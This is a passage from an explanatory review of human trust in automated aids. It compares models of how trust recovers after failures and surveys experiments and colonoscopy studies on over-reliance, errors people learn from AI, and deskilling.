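| Trust before the failure | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Trust after the failure | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Successes needed to return to 0.80 | 16 | 16 |

Experience makes the loss smaller, but both users need 16 successes to recover fully, because a trust of 0.80 requires α to be four times β and the failure has added 4 to β. An experimenter who stopped measuring once trust was within 0.05 of its old level would conclude that the experienced user had never lost trust.

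If an aid's reliability stays at 90%, trust in the Beta model approaches 0.69 under these settings. The learning rule, with its rates of 10% and 40%, gives the same long-run average, but trust keeps jumping up and down instead of settling.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. They predicted each person's trust ratings using data from the other 38. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for an equation like Lee and Moray's and 0.139 for Optimo, which infers trust from the automation's performance and the user's behaviour. The comparison put Optimo at a disadvantage because Guo and Yang had to remove its behavioural data.

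The model also seldom forecast more than ten trials ahead, because it received each person's first ten ratings and then every tenth one. When it received a rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. A comparison with the simplest forecast, that trust stays at the last reported value, would have shown how much the equation improved the forecasts.

### Does recovery follow events or the clock?

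In Lee and Moray's equation, the learning rule and the Beta model, trust changes only when something happens. If the waterworks operator's aid gives no diagnoses for three months, her modelled trust is the same on the last day as on the first. Engineering models often update trust every second instead, so it can drift even when nothing goes right or wrong.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) uses different coefficients depending on whether the automation is doing better or worse than its average so far. In the study, 51 people supervised simulated robots that searched for survivors. For one group of participants, the coefficients imply that trust moves halfway to its new level in about one minute when the robots perform poorly and about four minutes when they perform well.

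A model based on elapsed time is convenient for continuous tasks. When a car stays in its lane for ten minutes, there is no obvious number of successes to count, so anyone applying the learning rule has to define a success arbitrarily. But converting trials to seconds is risky. Raeth and Reising adapted Lee and Moray's equation to a simulated combat flight with steps of 12 seconds. With the original coefficients, a half-life of 1.2 trials would become about 15 seconds, but the pasteurisation data give no evidence that pilots forget a failure so quickly. They replaced the previous trial's values with averages over a longer history, but chose the length of that history without fitting it to pilots' ratings.

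Trust could depend on both the aid's successes and failures and the passage of time. Suppose a failure lowers an operator's trust from 0.80 to 0.48, and forgetting alone would halve that loss every 30 days. After 12 weeks without using the aid, her trust would be back at 0.75. In a 72-minute laboratory session, forgetting would restore only about 0.1% of the loss, so even a very precise experiment would miss it. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their participants' 100 trials took place within a short period. Researchers could estimate both effects by giving some people 12 successes in an hour and others 12 over several weeks.

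### Does one curve fit everyone?

People differ too much for a single curve to describe them all. Guo and Yang identified three types among their 39 participants. Most followed the Beta model fairly well, while the trust of some "oscillators" swung widely. A few "disbelievers" reported very low trust whatever the drones did, so a recovery time isn't meaningful for them.

Williams and colleagues also found three groups of participants. Trust rose and fell at similar speeds in about 59% of participants, fell faster than it rose in 33%, and rose faster than it fell in 8%. They fitted their equations to one session and tested them on the next. The largest prediction error was smaller for each of the three group equations than for a single equation covering everyone. However, if each group's figure includes only its own members, the comparison favours the group equations, because the largest error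 among the roughly four people in the smallest group will usually be smaller than the largest among all 51.

The more serious problem is that an average curve may not describe any individual operator. Suppose every operator's trust falls to 0.48 after a failure and stays there until one success convinces her that the aid is sound, when it jumps back to 0.80. If each success has a 10% chance of doing this, average trust after n successes is 0.80 − 0.32 × 0.9ⁿ, a smooth curve in which the average loss halves every 6.6 successes. After seven successes, average trust is 0.65, but 52% of operators are at 0.80 and the other 48% are still at 0.48.

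A manager who relied on the average would expect operators to be moderately cautious, even though about half are fully cautious and the rest are not cautious at all. The average also doesn't show whether trust returns suddenly or gradually, because the curve would be exactly the same if each operator regained 10% of the lost trust with every success. If trust returns suddenly, modelling how long an operator stays cautious requires a survival function, like the one for detection delay, rather than a trust curve.

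An average can stay flat even when trust changes in individual cases. In the simulations in *The Dynamics of Trust* (2026), average trust stays near its starting level while trust falls sharply in some runs and rises unexpectedly in others. Simulations show only that this can happen, but the flat averages in the colour-judging experiments by Holland and colleagues could likewise hide increases in some people's trust and decreases in others'.

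*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) assumes that users switch in and out of a hidden state of high trust, and estimates the probability that a user is in it. This probability rose and fell with participants' median trust ratings. This doesn't show that individuals switch suddenly, because the paper averaged the ratings over three trials and then compared medians, which smooths out sudden changes. Plotting each person's rating after every success would be more informative.

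### Does trust predict reliance?

Lee's thesis provides some of the best evidence that trust, combined with other factors, predicts operators' use of automation. In further experiments with the pasteurisation plant, a time-series model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The model included operators' trust, their confidence in their own manual control and their stable individual biases towards using automation, so the percentages don't measure what trust contributes alone.

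An operator's self-confidence can change how long a failure affects her reliance on automation. Suppose she uses the automation only when her trust in it exceeds her confidence in herself. After a failure, her trust falls to 0.48 under the learning rule. If her self-confidence is 0.70, she turns the automation back on after six successes. If handling the failure by hand has raised her self-confidence to 0.85, she waits for 12 successes. The longer wait is due to her higher self-confidence, since her trust follows the same path in both cases.

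*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) uses similar thresholds for 16 drivers in a simulated automated car. The car never failed, but construction zones made the drive harder. In the model, a driver leaves the automation on if trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough or mental workload is high enough. For three drivers, changes in perceived risk alone explained the predicted changes in reliance, so measuring their trust would not have helped predict their reliance.

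Jeevanandam and Jain then took the seven drivers whom the model fitted best, estimated its coefficients from the first half of each drive and predicted the second half. The model was right about reliance more than 80% of the time for four drivers, but only 36%, 41% and 67% of the time for the other three. A high score can mean little if a driver rarely touches the controls. For one driver, the model fitted to the whole drive predicted no change in reliance and was still right 90% of the time. The model also predicted all three times that another driver took over in the second half, which is better evidence in its favor.

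Reliance also affects trust, because an operator who doesn't check the aid may not notice when it fails. That failure then enters the equations as a success. Suppose an aid is 90% reliable and an operator notices only half of its errors. The aid looks 95% reliable to her, and under the learning rule her average trust settles at 0.83 instead of 0.69. If higher trust makes her check less, she will notice even fewer errors. Guo and Yang's model assumes that the user learns the result of every task immediately, so it leaves out unnoticed failures, where automation bias does the most harm.

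### Full recovery and no recovery

| Model | When trust or reliance recovers fully | When it does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray's equation | Within a few trials of the fault ending, if performance also returns | Only if faults or poor performance continue |
| Simple learning rule | After about nine successes in the worked example | Only if the operator learns almost nothing from successes or stops observing them |
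| Li and Steyvers | As surprising successes accumulate | If the person's learning rates are close to zero |
| Beta model | After 16 successes in the worked example | Never strictly, but a long record of failures can delay recovery almost indefinitely |
| Sudden switching | At a different moment for each person | If the chance of switching back is close to zero |
| Williams and colleagues | Gradually, over minutes of good performance | If performance stays poor |
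| Jeevanandam and Jain | When trust, risk or workload crosses the driver's threshold | If all three settle on the wrong side of their thresholds |

Some people have learning rates close to zero. Li and Steyvers gave one group an AI that was more often right when it sounded less confident. After 30 trials of feedback, 44% of this group still judged the AI correctly no more than 60% of the time. After the AI's errors, they had adjusted how they interpreted its confidence about 30 times more slowly than those who learned.

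Almost any of these models could reproduce how quickly drivers' trust recovered after two swerves in Ebinger and colleagues' study. Holland and Neyedli's colour-judging experiment with feedback is a much harder test, because the group whose aid improved and the group whose aid declined each saw about 225 correct recommendations and 75 wrong ones, but in opposite orders.

The learning rule gives recent events the most weight. With the rates used above, trust ends near 1.0 for the improving aid and averages about 0.2 in the last block for the declining one. In the Beta model, the order of events does not affect the final level, so both groups end at 0.44 when they start from α = 8 and β = 2. After the first 250 decisions with the improving aid, a user in the Beta model would need another 1,025 successes for trust to reach 0.80. The learning rule can raise trust from zero to 0.80 in 16 successes.

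Neither forecast matches the trust ratings, which were flat and stayed higher among people who had started with the perfect aid. The Beta model comes closer because it predicts that a poor start will keep trust low for hundreds of decisions. But it was built for automation of constant reliability, and it would have to give early experiences more weight than later ones to reproduce this result.

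## Does over-reliance outlast the session or the aid?

In online experiments, people have kept making a faulty AI's mistakes after researchers switched it off, but the experiments followed them for only a few minutes. After four Polish clinics introduced an AI that spots growths in the bowel, doctors working without it found them in fewer patients than before, though the AI may not have been the cause. Researchers know even less about whether people who take a long break from an aid rely on it just as much when they return.

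### What could carry over

If the waterworks operator diagnoses faults less well than her colleagues after losing her aid, she may have kept a habit of not checking. She may also have lost skill, which isn't automation bias but can delay her response just as much. Or she may have learned a mistake from the aid, such as reading a pattern of pressures as a blocked valve when it means a leak.

Her manager could tell these apart by giving her a mixture of faults and logging which gauges she opens.

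| What carried over | Faults the aid used to get wrong | Other faults | Gauges opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of not checking | More errors than colleagues | More errors than colleagues | Fewer than colleagues |
| An error learned from the aid | Many errors, the same as the aid's | Few errors | About as many |
| A loss of skill | Slow or wrong | Slow or wrong | As many or more |

### Returning after a break

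People seem to carry over little of what they learn about an aid in a few hours. In the process-control experiment with a one-week gap, the differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the test. In another process-control experiment, 40 people trained for three hours with automation that was either 100% or 50% reliable, then were tested for two and a half hours with automation that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Their training had little effect on their performance or complacency. They became complacent when the automation was reliable during the test itself. Each of the four combinations of training and test had a small group, so a moderate effect of training could have gone unnoticed.

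Results from three hours of training may also not apply to an operator who has relied on the same aid for years. There is very little evidence about breaks of several months. Beringer and Harris retested pilots after nine months, but their retest concerns the benefit of having experienced failures, not how long over-reliance lasts.

The test proposed earlier for post-failure caution, in which the aid misdiagnoses the first fault after a break, would also measure over-reliance. Researchers would need a comparison group that received the same wrong diagnosis without a break, because a high error rate after six months could mean either that the bias had lasted or that the fault was hard to spot.

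### Errors learned from an AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave people a simple task presented as medical diagnosis. Participants saw images of "tissue samples", each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether a fictitious disease was present by judging which colour was more common. Some participants also saw an AI's answer above each sample. The AI classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly but misclassified all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

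In one experiment, 100 people classified the 60 samples with the AI and 99 did so alone. Both groups then classified another 25 samples without help. In the second phase, the group that had used the AI got 18% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 5% for the other group. The AI group misclassified only 2% of the samples with 60% dark cells, where the majority was just as narrow. General carelessness would have raised both of the AI group's error rates, so these participants were repeating the AI's particular mistake.

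In the next experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, in different orders. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the 40/60 samples wrong with its help and 33% wrong without it afterwards, which was not a significant improvement. Those who started alone got 7% wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% once the AI began giving advice. Practice without the AI did not protect people from its errors, contrary to what Vicente and Matute had expected.

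Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, repeated the test with 243 people and an AI that was always wrong about the samples with 60% dark cells. This time, one group never received any help.

| Experiment | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal | Errors without any exposure to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, AI then no AI | 35% | 18% | 5% |
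| 2023, both orders | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, warning about AI errors | 32% | 15% | 6% |

All the percentages are for the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. The effect has appeared repeatedly, but the same two researchers ran all these experiments with the same kind of image.

People may have made these errors because they needed time to start looking carefully again after relying on the AI, or because they had learned a wrong rule from it. Vicente and Matute included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had used the AI classified 58% of these in the direction of its error, compared with 43% for people who had not. In the experiment with both orders, errors did not fall measurably over the 40 unaided samples, although they should have if people were gradually regaining their concentration.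 Both findings favour a learned rule. However, the published procedure mentions feedback only during practice, so participants may have had no way to know they were still making mistakes. A doctor who later saw laboratory results might unlearn the rule much faster.

Participants also varied widely around these averages. If everyone who had used the AI in the first of these experiments had the same 18% chance of misclassifying each 40/60 sample, the standard deviation of individual error rates would have been about 17 percentage points. It was actually 31. A minority therefore seem to have repeated the AI's error often, while many others rarely or never did.

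Vicente and Matute's experiments do not support their description of the AI's influence as long-term. The 2026 experiment with 243 people took about 13 minutes on average, including practice, and the unaided phase began as soon as the AI was switched off. The learned error therefore lasted at least a few minutes, but nobody tested the participants again the next day.

Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves in several kinds of task. These findings from other settings are suggestive, but neither shows how long the change lasts once people stop using the AI.

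### Can a warning prevent learned errors?

A warning before the task may reduce the errors people learn from an AI. In the first of Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments, students who were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong got 7% of the critical samples wrong after the AI was removed, compared with 13% for students told that 80% were correct and 19% for students given no figure. In the second experiment, participants who were warned only that AI can be biased and make mistakes had an error rate of about 14% after the AI was removed, compared with about 28% for those who weren't warned.

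In the third experiment, people who had received the warning had a 15% error rate after the AI was removed, which was not significantly different from the 6% among people who had never used it. People who had used the AI without a warning had a 24% error rate, which was significantly higher than that 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the learned error. But the direct test of the warning is the comparison between the two groups that had used the AI, and they did not differ significantly. The warning probably helps somewhat, because the results went in the same direction in all three experiments, but it made no significant difference to how people classified the ambiguous samples in the first two.

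Noticing an AI's mistakes does not fully protect people from its influence. In the 2023 experiment with both orders, about 81% of participants said they had detected errors in the AI's advice. People can know that an AI is sometimes wrong without knowing which of their own judgements it has affected.

### Skills that practice would have built

Manzey and colleagues also tested what happens to people's skills when they lose an aid. In their experiment with three kinds of diagnostic aid, the students worked by hand for 40 minutes before and after their two hours with an aid.

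The students did not get worse at diagnosing faults. Those who had used an aid identified about as many faults correctly in the last block as in the first, and did so faster. They had been checking the aid's diagnoses, so they had probably kept practising many of the skills they needed to diagnose faults themselves.

The results were different for controlling the system during a fault, which the researchers measured by how long the oxygen level stayed outside its target range. Students whose aid had left the control actions to them improved considerably between the first and last blocks, while students whose aid had carried out these actions got slightly worse. The difference in change was statistically significant, but Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence as weak. They had combined the two groups that had less automation for this comparison, and had lost four students' data to technical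 problems.

The students had learned the task only days earlier at most and were still improving, so the most automated aid may mainly have deprived them of practice, and "skill loss" may be the wrong name for this result. An experienced operator has more skill to lose but may also lose it more slowly. Manzey and colleagues mention a similar result from Endsley and Kiris, who found that people took longer to make planning decisions when they went back to working by hand, especially after using a highly automated aid. In both cases, people returned to manual work soon after the automation ended, so neither result shows how long the problem would have lasted.

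### Colonoscopy on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from AI-off days in the three months after.

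The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had already learned to work without the aid. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study did not compare these centres with any that hadn't introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the result. Patients were slightly younger in the second period, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that other differences between the patients probably remained. She adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing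 the camera, when they do much of the searching, and did not make clear whether all the patients examined without AI had been assigned at random.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier workload might be to blame, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But the doctors' total workload may have risen much less, because the figures cover only diagnostic examinations, and Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. Those patients may, however, have differed from earlier ones in ways that the researchers didn't record.

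In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still about three points below the rate before its introduction. The doctors may have become less vigilant on all days, with the AI making up for half of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Data from similar centres without AI could help separate these explanations.

The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 male doctors, it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high rate in one period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

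### Lost skill or changed habit?

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits. For example, a doctor who is used to the AI marking growths on the screen might scan the bowel less actively when working without it. An earlier eye-tracking study found that people's eyes travelled less when they watched colonoscopy videos with AI, but, as Zhou notes, it did not test whether using AI affects later performance.

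In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, which they see as a momentary failure of judgement, from "skill reallocation". In skill reallocation, clinicians practise a task less over time because a tool does it reliably, and they turn their attention to other things. The letter considers this reallocation safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the tool fails, and recommends regular practice with the AI switched off.

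Their distinction is useful, but the Polish centres already had regular AI-off days, and the detection rate on those days fell. If the AI was responsible, occasional work without it was not enough to prevent the decline. Deliberate practice with feedback on missed growths might work better. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than reach definitive conclusions.

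### Three years of working with AI

A longer study found no such decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced continued to improve when they worked without it. Those with lower initial rates showed no significant change.

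The study makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, at least where doctors keep working both with and without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, goes too far in calling it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not erode doctors' skills. All the doctors worked at a single centre, none were beginners, and developers of the AI were among the researchers. Doctors also tend to improve over three years anyway, and without a group that never used AI, the study can't show whether those who improved would have improved more without it.

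*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found more large adenomas, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate, when the AI was off. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so sicker patients may have ended up in the group without AI despite the attempt to match the groups. It would also be surprising if AI made experienced doctors miss half of all invasive cancers. In any case, this comparison concerns the effect of AI while it is on, so it provides little evidence about carry-over.

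Neither colonoscopy study measured how often doctors followed wrong output from the AI, so neither shows whether automation bias grew or faded over the months. Both studies also pooled examinations done soon after AI use with any done later. A better trial would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for six months and others to work without it, then remove it from everyone and record detection rates week by week. If the doctors who had used AI caught up within a few days, a change of habit would be the more likely explanation. If they took months, they would probably have lost some skill.
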